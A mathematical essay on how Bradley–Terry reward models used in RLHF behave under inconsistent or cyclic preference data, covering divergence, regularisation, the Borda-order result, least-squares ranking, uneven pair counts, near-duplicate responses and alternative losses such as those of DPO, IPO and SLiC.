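The usual RLHF dataset fails the condition badly because it has one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair, so every comparison is unanimous. If the reward function could score each response independently, training would push the gap between the two rewards in every pair toward infinity, and nothing would link the rewards for one prompt to those for another. A finite fit must come from the limits of the reward model, which has to use the same parameters for every prompt, or from how developers train it.

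### Rewards that are linear in features

For linear reward functions, the matching condition comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For each label, let z be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. With weights w, the reward gap is w·z, and the loss for that label is log(1 + e^(−w·z)). The earlier argument about directions still works, but the directions are now changes in the weights.

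Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, distinguish three cases:

- Complete separation: some weights v make v·z positive for every label. The comparisons are then feasible for the linear class, and the loss approaches zero as the weights grow.
- Quasi-complete separation: some weights make v·z positive for at least one label and zero for the others, but no weights make it positive for all of them. The loss has no minimum, but it can't approach zero either.
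- Overlap: any change in the weights that widens the gap in favour of one label's winner narrows it for another's. A finite minimum exists, and it is unique if no change in the weights leaves every gap the same.

If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the rest, overlap and linked comparisons together are equivalent to the Zermelo–Ford condition.

The loss over a restricted class of reward functions can have a minimum even when the comparisons contain no cycle. Suppose length is the only feature, three responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and an annotator compares every pair, preferring the medium response to both others and the short one to the long one. An unrestricted reward function could fit all three comparisons, and its rewards would diverge. A linear one needs a positive weight on length to fit the medium response's win over the short one and a negative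 weight to fit the other two labels, so its loss has a minimum, at a weight of about −0.76.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* describes disagreement between voters as an implicit limit on the size of the weights. If two voters disagree about a pair, their two loss terms add up to at least the absolute reward gap, so a large gap in either direction means a large loss. If the feature differences within disputed pairs span the whole feature space, no weight can grow without limit.

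### Making the fit finite

Developers can guarantee a minimum by adding a penalty on large rewards, such as λ times the sum of their squares, with λ positive. The penalty grows faster than any term of the loss can fall, so a unique minimiser exists for any data. The penalty also fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward. But it helps determine the size of the rewards. For the same single label "a over b", the fitted gap is about 1.6 with λ = 0.1, 3.4 with λ = 0.01, and 5.2 with λ = 0.001.

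A similar remedy is to add a fraction of a label in each direction. Xing added half a win to each side of every pair before computing log-odds from the Chatbot Arena votes. For a pair with a single label, this changes 1–0 to 1.5–0.5 and gives log-odds of log 3, or about 1.1. With such counts, the loss is guaranteed to have a minimum whenever the comparisons link all the responses.

Stopping training early also keeps the rewards finite, but their values then depend on when training stops. With one label, equal starting rewards and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the gap between the two rewards is about 5.3 after 1,000 steps and 7.6 after 10,000. The gap grows logarithmically, so a developer might easily mistake its slow growth for convergence.

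Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only for a ranking. For each feasible ranking, they find the greatest lower bound on the loss over all linear reward functions that agree with it, allowing ties. A ranking is a valid output if its bound equals the bound over all linear reward functions. Some reward functions that agree with a valid ranking therefore come arbitrarily close to the overall bound. At least one ranking always qualifies, because there are finitely many and one must have the smallest bound.

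With an unrestricted class, the definition gives the expected ranking a, b, c for the three consistent labels. For the cycle with d below it, all six rankings that put d last satisfy the definition, because tied rewards for a, b and c agree with any order of the three. The definition therefore gives the output a meaning even when the loss has no minimum, but it doesn't supply the numerical rewards that reinforcement learning needs.

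### What a cycle costs

Cycles keep the rewards finite, but they also prevent a good fit. Suppose k labels form a single cycle, and let t₁, …, t_k be the loser's reward minus the winner's in each label. These differences sum to zero because they go around a cycle. The loss on each label is log(1 + e^t), which is convex, so the average loss over the k labels is at least log(1 + e⁰) = log 2. The total loss over the cycle is therefore at least k log 2, and it equals k log 2 only if all the items in the cycle have equal rewards.

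A reward function can get at most k − 1 of the k labels in a cycle right, because rewards can't rank responses in a cycle. It can reach k − 1 by ranking the responses along the cycle from any starting point. But for a single cycle, the reward function with the lowest loss gets fewer labels right. With labels a over b, b over c and c over a, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 get two labels right and give a total loss of 2.75. Equal rewards give a loss of 2.08, although they don't put any preferred response ahead.

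If a dataset contains several cycles that share no labels, adding up the minimum loss and the minimum number of errors for each cycle gives lower bounds for the whole dataset. In the three-response example, 24 of the 30 labels divide into eleven such cycles: nine pairs of opposite labels and two copies of the cycle through a, b and c. Any reward function therefore gets at least 11 labels wrong and at most 19 right, and the ranking a, b, c gets 19 right. The loss must be at least 24 log 2, or about 16.6. The actual minimum is about 19.6, not far below the loss of 20.8 for equal rewards.

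### Neural networks

These limits on loss and accuracy also apply to neural networks. The loss is still convex in the rewards, but it may not be convex in the network's parameters, because the rewards are not a linear function of them.

Two parameters are enough to make the loss nonconvex. Suppose the reward is u·v·x, where x is 1 for response a and 0 for response b, and the data have three labels for a over b and one for b over a. The loss is lowest when u·v = log 3, for example when u and v are both about 1.05 or both about −1.05. Halfway between these two solutions, at u = v = 0, the loss is higher, which can't happen with a convex function. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent started there would never move.

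Infinitely many pairs of parameters give the best reward gap in this example. This is harmless for a and b, because a's reward is the same under every such pair, and so is b's. But in a larger network, two sets of parameters can produce matching rewards for every training response and different rewards for a new one, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which set training will reach.

A network's weights can also diverge on consistent data. If a network with a linear final layer gets every label right, scaling up that layer's weights without limit drives the loss towards zero. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* bounds the parameters in its theorem about networks with one hidden layer. A continuous loss always reaches a minimum over a closed and bounded set of parameters, though it may do so at many points.

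## What the fitted rewards mean when no reward produced the data

Fitting a reward function to the three-response example gives three definite numbers. If the annotators' true preference probabilities resemble the observed shares, no reward function produced the data, so the numbers can't be estimates of one. Instead, the reward function that minimises the loss is the one whose predictions come closest on average to the preference probabilities. It also predicts the correct total number of wins for every response and, when preferences are weak, is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds. These results assume that the loss has a minimum and that the reward function can give each response any number.

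### The closest predictor

Suppose annotators prefer a to b with probability q, and the model predicts p. A label for a adds −log p to the loss and a label for b adds −log(1 − p), so the average loss per label is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

We can split this into two parts. One is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), the entropy of the labels, which is the loss of a model that predicts q exactly. The rest is

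q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence from the true probability q to the predicted probability p, which is the average extra loss from predicting p instead of q. It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. Training changes p but can't change the entropy, so minimising the loss means minimising the KL divergence.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the same result for a whole dataset. The expected loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence over the compared pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. For a finite dataset, the observed shares replace the true probabilities.

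If some reward function matches every probability, its average KL divergence is zero, and any reward function that makes different predictions on the compared pairs has a higher average. The fit then recovers the true reward up to a constant, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. If no reward function matches every probability, the smallest possible average is positive, and more labels can't reduce it.

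Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They took preference probabilities produced by a known reward function and changed them so that no reward function could produce them, while keeping the closest reward function the same. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned rewards, which run from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall to 2.8 points on the unchanged data. More labels brought the network closer to the best available reward function but left most of its prediction error.

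The minimiser may get several narrow majorities wrong if that brings it closer to a wide one, so the closest fit isn't necessarily the one that agrees with the most majorities. If annotators split 60–40 and the model predicts 40–60, the extra loss is only 0.08 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If they split 90–10 and the model predicts 10–90, the extra loss is 1.76 nats, more than twenty times as much.

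### Matched wins

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Let p be the predicted probability that response i wins a given comparison. If we raise r(i) slightly, the loss on a label that i won falls at rate 1 − p, and the loss on a label that i lost rises at rate p. Adding these rates over all of i's labels gives its predicted number of wins minus its actual number of wins. The slope is zero when the two are equal:

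Σⱼ n(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = number of wins for i,

where n(i, j) is the number of labels on the pair. The minimiser satisfies one such equation for every response, and since the loss is convex, any rewards that satisfy all the equations are a minimiser.

In the three-response example, a has 9 + 4 = 13 wins, c has 4 + 6 = 10, and b has 1 + 6 = 7. Reversing every label and swapping the names a and b gives back the same data, so the rewards of a, c and b must have the form t, 0 and −t. The equation for a is then

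10σ(2t) + 10σ(t) = 13,

which gives t ≈ 0.417. The fitted rewards are about +0.417 for a, 0 for c and −0.417 for b.

| Preference | Observed | Fitted | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 69.7% | 0.119 |
| b over c | 60% | 39.7% | 0.083 |
| c over a | 60% | 39.7% | 0.083 |

The fitted reward function has an average loss of 0.652 nats per comparison, about 0.095 more than the 0.557 of a model that predicted the observed shares exactly. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the best reward function achieves only about 30% of the possible improvement over guessing.

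The fitted ranking is a, c, b, which disagrees with two of the three majorities. It gets 17 of the 30 labels right. The rankings a, b, c and c, a, b each get 19 right, the most possible, but rewards that produce either one have a higher training loss. Response a comes first because its 9–1 win over b more than makes up for its 4–6 loss to c, and b comes last because its 6–4 win over c doesn't make up for its 1–9 loss to a.

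All three fitted probabilities are too low by the same 20.3 percentage points, as the matched-wins equation requires. If the model predicts too few wins for a against b, it must predict too many for a against c by the same number, and the errors for b and c must balance in the same way. Because the three pairs have equal numbers of labels, the errors must have the same size and direction around the cycle.

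### The Borda order

If every pair has the same number of labels, the fitted ranking is simply the order of the responses by total wins. To see this, we give each response an extra half-win for an imaginary comparison with itself. With n labels per pair, a response with reward x then has a predicted total of

n Σⱼ σ(x − r(j)),

where the sum runs over all the responses. This is the same increasing function of x for every response, so a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins. Predicted wins equal actual wins, so it has more actual wins too, and the reverse also holds. The argument works for any curve that always rises, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out. If the curve has flat stretches, two responses can have different rewards and the same number of predicted wins.

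Ranking responses by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. If every voter ranks every response, a response's total points equal its total pairwise wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward gives the Borda order, even when the labels depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as which annotator gave them. The proof also covers a penalty on the squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of x to the function above. The sum is still increasing, so the order stays the same, although predicted wins no longer match actual wins exactly. With the penalty, the result also applies to perfectly consistent labels, for which the loss without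 a penalty has no minimum.

When every annotator ranks all the responses, the Borda order is Pareto optimal, meaning that if everyone prefers a to b, it ranks a above b. In that case, anyone who ranks b above some third response also ranks a above it, so a has at least as many wins as b against every other response. Since a also wins every comparison with b, it has more wins in total. Ge and colleagues note that the Borda count has this property but that linear reward functions can't always produce the Borda order.

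The result also depends on each pair having the same number of labels. If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the fitted order can differ from the order of win totals or win rates.

### The part no reward function can represent

For weak preferences, we can describe the fitted rewards without solving any equations numerically. When t is small, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. If we write ℓ(i, j) for the log-odds that i beats j and use this approximation on both sides of the matched-wins equation, it becomes

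Σⱼ n(i, j) [ℓ(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))] ≈ 0.

This is the condition for minimising a weighted sum of squared errors, where each pair's error is the difference between its log-odds and its reward gap, and its weight is its number of labels. Xing proves that the logistic fit approaches this least-squares solution as the log-odds shrink, and that the difference between the two falls in proportion to the cube of the log-odds' size. If every pair has the same number of labels, the least-squares reward of a response is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting its comparison with itself as zero.

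*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) developed least-squares ranking of this kind, now often called HodgeRank. The method splits the pairwise preferences into the best-fitting reward differences and a cyclic part, which is the remainder. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. For three responses with equal numbers of labels for each pair, the cyclic part on each step of the cycle is a third of the sum around the cycle.

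In the three-response example, response a has log-odds of 2.20 against b and −0.41 against c, so its least-squares reward is (2.20 − 0.41)/3, or about 0.60. The reward of c is 0 and that of b is −0.60. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3.01, so the cyclic part is 1.00 on each step. Adding this to the reward gap of 1.19 between a and b recovers their log-odds of about 2.20. The cyclic part makes up 58% of the squared size of the log-odds, compared with about 4% in the Chatbot Arena votes.

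When the probabilities are near one half, discarding the cyclic part increases the loss by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, with each pair again weighted by its number of labels. The KL divergence between two such probabilities is about twice their squared difference, and that difference is about a quarter of the difference in log-odds, so the factor is 2 × (1/4)² = 1/8.

The approximation is rough for the three-response example because log-odds of 2.20 are not small. The rule predicts an extra loss of 0.126 nats per comparison, about a third more than the actual 0.095, and the least-squares rewards are ±0.60, compared with fitted rewards of ±0.417. Suppose we divide all the log-odds by five, so that a beats b about 61% of the time and the other two majorities are about 52%. The least-squares rewards are then within 2% of the fitted ones, and the predicted extra loss is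 within about 1% of the actual loss. Xing reports that the rule also works fairly well on the Chatbot Arena votes, where it predicts an extra loss of 0.0038 bits per vote and the actual loss is 0.0034.

With strong preferences, least squares can even give a different ranking from the logistic fit. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and c 75% of the time, while b beats c 94% of the time, with equal numbers of labels for each pair. The logistic fit puts a slightly ahead, because a's win rates add up to 1.35 and b's to 1.34. Least squares puts b ahead, because b's 94% corresponds to log-odds of 2.75, which brings its average log-odds to 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) makes the general point that, with win–loss data, comparing every pair equally often isn't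 enough to make a Bradley–Terry fit recover the reward-difference part of the log-odds, because the fit minimises the KL divergence between probabilities.

A symmetric cycle has only a cyclic part. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, every response wins half its comparisons, so all the fitted rewards are equal. The model predicts 50% for every pair, at an extra loss of 0.057 nats (the rule gives 0.060). Annotators who flipped coins would lead to the same rewards, and also to the same training loss, because a model that predicts 50% has a loss of log 2 per label whatever the labels are. A developer has to look at the win rates to tell circular preferences from indifference.

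Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the cyclic part alongside any ranking, to show how far to trust the ranking. If the cyclic part is large, they see no reason to treat the ranking as more informative than the cycles. By that standard, the ranking a, c, b deserves little confidence, even though minimizing the loss yields only that ranking.

The location of the cycles matters as well as their size. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who have no consensus among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles then lie within groups of similar items, so a reward function can separate the groups but can't reliably order the foods within them. Only the large reward gaps in a reward model would then be trustworthy.

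### When the majorities are consistent and the fit still disagrees

When majorities form a cycle, any ranking contradicts at least one of them, so that is hard to count as a flaw in the fit. It is a more serious problem when one ranking agrees with every majority and the fit produces a different one.

In Xing's example with uneven attention, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the true rewards and with every majority, but the logistic fit puts B above A when ε is small and each pair has the same number of labels. The log-odds are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C, so the average log-odds are 2ε/3 for A, 4ε/3 for B and −2ε for C.

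The same thing happens at realistic sizes. With ε = 0.4 and 100 comparisons of each pair, A would win about 120 times (60 against each of the others) and B about 128 times (40 against A and 88 against C). The fitted rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B 47% of the time instead of 60%. More labels would only make this result more certain. Reinforcement learning would then steer the language model towards B, although A is better and most labels on that pair favour it.

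This example violates a principle that Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. Under this principle, if a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the output should be that ranking. The ranking A, B, C is feasible here because the reward function can take any values.

Much larger majorities can lose too. Suppose there are ten responses, 89% of annotators rank A first and B second, and the other 11% rank B first and A last. A averages 9 × 0.89 = 8.01 points and B averages 8 × 0.89 + 9 × 0.11 = 8.11, so the fit ranks B first. If every annotator ranks all m responses consistently, each one who prefers A to B gives A at least one more point than B, and each one who prefers B gives B at most m − 1 more points than A. A must therefore score higher than B once its majority over B exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three responses and 90% for ten.

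### What the size of a majority adds

The standard reply is that majority rule wastes information, because it treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, whereas the Borda count uses the size of each majority. Whether the extra information helps depends on why the majorities differ in size.

If the labels are noisy readings of a true reward, it clearly helps. For three responses and equal numbers of labels, the least-squares reward gap between A and B is

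(2/3) × ℓ(A, B) + (1/3) × [ℓ(A, C) + ℓ(C, B)].

The first term uses the direct comparison, and the second the indirect route through C. The indirect route adds two noisy measurements, so it has twice the variance and should get half the weight, as it does here. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, the direct evidence favours A by 0.4 and the indirect evidence favours B by 1.6, so the weighted average favours B by about 0.27. With ten labels per pair, A's 6–4 win over B could easily be luck, so it would be reasonable to let the results against C influence the answer.

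This defence fails when each pair has thousands of labels, because the direct comparison then shows almost exactly how often annotators prefer A to B. The conflict with the indirect route can't be sampling error, so averaging the two mixes annotators' preference between A and B with their preferences on the other two pairs, without reducing noise. The fit is still the best predictor on average over the three pairs, but that doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether A or B is better.

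Under Xing's explanation, the size of a majority is misleading. B's 88% win rate against C reflects how easily annotators notice B's advantage. Uneven attention alone can't reverse a preference, so if an option's true probability of beating another is above 50%, annotators do prefer it, and a developer should follow the majorities.

B can be the sensible choice if the win rates come from annotators who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example equivalent to one in which 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A then beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. These win rates are almost the same as Xing's. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, so someone who wants a broadly acceptable response could reasonably choose B. The Borda count also favors B, by 1.3 points per annotator to 1.2. Someone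 who thinks that the first choice of 60% should win will still object.

Pairwise labels can't show which explanation is right. Xing proves that if annotators' attention and default tendencies can vary freely from pair to pair, any rewards are compatible with the same preference probabilities. If annotators have no default tendencies, any rewards that agree with all the majority preferences are compatible with those probabilities. A larger reward model or more of the same labels would not remove this ambiguity. Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so response times contained information about the size of the gap that single labels almost entirely lacked.

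### Annotators who disagree about values

Ge and colleagues have a more basic objection to maximum likelihood. It fits a tradition that treats people's preferences as noisy estimates of a common truth and tries to learn that truth. They argue that this assumption is wrong for AI alignment, where people can legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ. If 60% of annotators want frank medical advice and 40% want gentle advice, the 40% aren't misjudging a shared reward function.

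The Borda result answers part of this objection. The matched-wins equation follows from the loss, so it holds whatever produced the labels. A developer can therefore stop assuming a common truth and describe the fit as a vote, in which each annotator's comparisons count equally and unanimous preferences prevail. This coherently describes how the procedure handles conflicting values, at least when everyone ranks the same responses.

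Developers usually choose the logistic loss because it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate under Bradley–Terry. Without that model, they need a separate argument for using the Borda count over the many other voting rules. A preference for compromise is one such argument, but few developers choose the logistic loss for that reason.

The Borda result also covers only the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning uses their sizes. Suppose 60% of annotators strongly prefer the frank answer and 40% strongly prefer the gentle one. The fitted reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked the frank answer 60% of the time, so a small gap can result from either strong disagreement or near indifference.

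For the same reason, the rewards don't measure how much good a response does on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues assign utilities to the electorate above. Response A is worth 10 to the 60% who like it and 0 to everyone else. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, so A is best, yet B gets the highest fitted reward. If A were worth only 4 to its supporters, its average would fall to 2.4 and B would be best. Nobody's ranking would change, so the labels would be the same. A method that uses only the labels therefore can't be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to every deterministic method, even with unlimited comparisons.

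They also show that the Borda count averages a response's percentile in each annotator's ranking of all the responses, rather than its utility. Two annotators who rank a response first contribute the same percentile, even if it is life-changing for one and the other only slightly prefers it to everything else. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. The fitted reward favours leaving it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

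In one case, percentiles and average utilities give the same order. Suppose each response has a fixed average utility, and individual judgements differ from it by independent random amounts with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on that distribution, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average utility. So if annotators are making noisy estimates of a common truth, the ranking can be right even when the noise doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It can be wrong when people disagree much more about some responses than about others.

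Voting rules also give people a reason to vote strategically, and the Borda count is well known for it. In the electorate above, B leads A by an average of 0.1 points per annotator. If slightly more than a sixth of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall by more than 0.1 points and A would win. Annotators who noticed this could change the reward model by misreporting their preferences. Anyone who assumed that the annotators were judging a common truth would see these labels as ordinary noise.

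Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of mixed values in real data. They used a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, and trained separate reward models on each half and on the combination. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness 52.4%, and the combined one 25.1%. The researchers attribute the combined model's failures to the Borda count, which can let a large advantage in helpfulness outweigh harm. The result shows that one reward function trained on two conflicting standards compromises between them. It is weaker evidence for the Borda count explanation, because the dataset has only one pair of responses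 per conversation and the theorem requires all pairs to be compared equally often.

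## How the choice of pairs and of loss changes the result

The fitted ranking is the Borda order only when every pair has the same number of labels, and developers rarely collect comparisons that evenly. If no reward function can produce the preferences, uneven counts change what the reward model learns, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Changing the loss, or replacing split votes with a single majority label, can also produce a different ranking from the same annotators.

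### How often each pair is compared

If some reward function matches every preference probability, it minimises the expected loss on each pair separately. A developer with unlimited data could therefore compare one pair a thousand times as often as another and still get the same rewards. With limited data, the number of comparisons per pair affects only how noisy the estimates are.

If no reward function matches every probability, the fit has to compromise between pairs, and pairs with more labels count for more. In the three-response example, a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. Suppose annotators keep these preferences, but the developer collects w times as many labels on b–c and on c–a as on a–b. Response c still wins exactly half of its comparisons, so its reward must lie midway between the other two, and we can write the rewards of a, c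 and b as t, 0 and −t. The matched-wins equation for a becomes

10σ(2t) + 10w σ(t) = 9 + 4w.

The left side equals 5 + 5w at t = 0 and increases with t, so t is positive when 9 + 4w > 5 + 5w, that is, when w < 4. The ranking is then a, c, b. At w = 4 all three responses tie, and above 4 the ranking is b, c, a.

| w | Reward of a | Reward of c | Reward of b | Predicted share preferring a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
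| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Very large | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 31% |

Annotators have the same preferences in every row, and 90% of them prefer a to b. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that a wins half its comparisons against each of b and c. The data has a winning 4 more comparisons than predicted against b and w fewer against c, so the two differences cancel when w = 4.

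A careful developer could cause this reversal by accident. A few labels are enough to show which response is preferred when the split is 90–10, but not when it is 60–40, so a developer might reasonably collect more labels for the close pairs, b–c and c–a. If the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model, the extra labels would only reduce noise. Here they also raise w, and once w passes 4, b gets the highest reward even though it loses to a in nine comparisons out of ten.

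With a perfectly symmetric cycle, the ranking depends only on how many labels each pair has. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. Equal counts give a three-way tie. Doubling the labels on a–b puts a first, doubling those on b–c puts b first, and doubling those on c–a puts c first.

### Comparisons drawn from a changing language model

In RLHF, the language model usually generates the responses that annotators compare, so how often it produces each response determines how often each pair appears. If a developer draws both responses independently from the language model, the pair x–y appears in proportion to the product of their shares of the language model's output. The share of x then multiplies both sides of the matched-wins equation for x and cancels. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by their win rate against a randomly drawn output of the language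 model, counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win.

In the three-response example, response a therefore ranks above b if c makes up less than two thirds of the outputs. Response a ranks above c if b makes up more than one sixth, and b ranks above c if a makes up less than one sixth.

Suppose the language model starts by producing each response a third of the time. The reward model ranks a first, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model until it produces a 80% of the time and the others 10% each. The developer then collects new comparisons and refits the reward model. Response a is now rarely compared with b, the response it usually beats, so c leads with a win rate of 57% to a's 53%. If training then shifts the language model to 80% c, the next reward model ranks b first, and if training shifts it to 80% b, the following reward model ranks a first again.

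Real training would probably shift less dramatically, because developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, and they may keep old comparisons in the dataset, which slows the changes in pair frequencies. But all the reward models in the example accurately summarise the same preferences, each measured against a different mix of opponents. A new reward model fitted to newly collected data therefore does not necessarily correct errors in the previous one.

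### Near-duplicate responses

Copies of a response have the same effect as extra labels on its pairs. If a dataset contains five versions of c that differ by a synonym or two, and annotators compare every pair equally often, then b and a each face c five times as often as they face each other. This is the case w = 5, so b ranks first. One extra copy of c is enough to lower a's reward from 0.42 to 0.20.

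Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, make this a formal requirement. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two responses almost the same reward. They require this only when the observed win rates match those of the population, so that the extra data can't help simply by reducing noise. They prove that the standard logistic fit with a penalty on squared rewards fails this requirement.

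Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each pair by the weights of both responses. They represent responses as points in a feature space and weight each one by the fraction of that space closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. For three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to about 0.34 and 0.24. The near-duplicate gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025, for a total of 0.42, which is close to the 0.375 the original had alone.

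The reweighted fit ranks responses by their weighted win rates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change only gradually across the feature space. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by gpt-4o-mini, which simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the dataset changed the topic with the highest average reward under the standard fit from romance to art, while the averages under the reweighted fit stayed roughly the same.

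This demonstration used simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are in practice. Each description appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair, so the experiment suggests that the idea also holds outside the theorem's assumptions.

Reweighting protects the ranking from accidental copies, but the ranking still depends on the mix of responses. The rule for a against b still applies, with weights in place of shares, so b ranks above a if c represents more than two thirds of the feature space. The developer has to define the space of possible responses and choose how to measure distance in it. Procaccia and colleagues interpret their loss as an approximation to the loss over every possible response, with all regions of the space counting equally. A developer who cares about the responses the language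 model produces would want different weights. With unlimited data, these choices don't matter when preferences are feasible, but they help define what "best" means when preferences are infeasible. I can't see how the comparisons themselves could settle them.

### What different losses do with a cycle

The logistic loss is only one way to penalise a reward function for disagreeing with a label. Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also use different losses. According to *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026), direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the logistic loss, IPO uses a squared loss with a margin, and SLiC uses a hinge loss.

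Let g be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The table compares five penalties on the simplest cycle (one label each for a over b, b over c and c over a) and on the three-response example with ten labels per pair.

| Penalty for a label | One label on each step of the cycle | Three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic: log(1 + e^(−g)) | Equal rewards only | a, c, b, with rewards 0.42, 0, −0.42 |
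| Exponential: e^(−g) | Equal rewards only | a, c, b, with rewards 0.22, 0, −0.22 |
| Squared with margin 1: (1 − g)² | Equal rewards only | a, c, b, with rewards 0.20, 0, −0.20 |
| Hinge: 1 − g if g < 1, otherwise 0 | Many solutions, including all six strict rankings | a is 1 above b, with c anywhere from b to a |
| One point if the ranking contradicts the label | a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b tie | a, b, c and c, a, b tie |

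Like the logistic loss, the exponential loss is strictly convex, so it also gives the responses in the cycle equal rewards. For a single pair in which one response wins with probability p, the reward gap that minimizes the exponential loss is half the log-odds, ½ log(p/(1 − p)). So if a Bradley–Terry reward function fits the probabilities, the exponential loss recovers it at half the scale, however often each pair appears.

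On infeasible data, the logistic and exponential losses can produce different rankings even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. In the earlier example, a beats b 60% of the time and c 75% of the time, and b beats c 94% of the time. The logistic fit ranks a narrowly first, but the exponential fit ranks b first. Response a loses to c a quarter of the time, and the exponential loss penalizes each of those defeats heavily once a's reward is well above c's.

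The squared loss penalizes any gap other than 1 between the winner's reward and the loser's. If a beats b with probability p, the average penalty is (g − (2p − 1))² plus a constant, where g is now a's reward minus b's. The best gap is therefore 2p − 1, which is a's share of the vote minus b's. When every pair has the same number of labels, each response's fitted reward is its average vote difference against all the responses, with the difference against itself counted as zero, so the rewards give exactly the Borda order. This loss also has a minimum on perfectly consistent data, because the penalty rises again once a gap exceeds 1.

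However, the squared loss can get the order wrong even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a, b, c and d have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only a with d, b with c, and c with d. The vote differences for these pairs are 0.96, 0.64 and 0.64, so the squared loss puts a 0.96 above d and b 1.27 above d, which wrongly ranks b above a. With enough labels, the logistic loss would recover the true rewards. Whether data are feasible thus depends on the loss as well as the class of reward functions. The log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle for the logistic and exponential losses, whereas the vote differences must do so for the squared loss.

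With the hinge loss, a label with a gap of 1 or more adds no loss. On the single cycle, a label with gap g adds at least 1 − g and the three gaps sum to zero, so the total loss is at least 3. Any rewards with no gap above 1 reach that minimum, including equal rewards and rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 in any order. One solution is therefore the ranking c, b, a, which contradicts two of the three labels. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting point and the optimiser's steps, so a strict ranking from a hinge loss may have no basis in the data.

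Some losses are smallest when the reward gap g is zero, such as a hinge without a margin, which equals −g when g is negative and zero otherwise. Equal rewards then give the lowest possible loss whatever the labels are. Such a loss has a minimum even on infeasible data, but that minimum gives no information about the preferences. Ge and colleagues exclude these losses from their analysis because equal rewards are compatible with every ranking.

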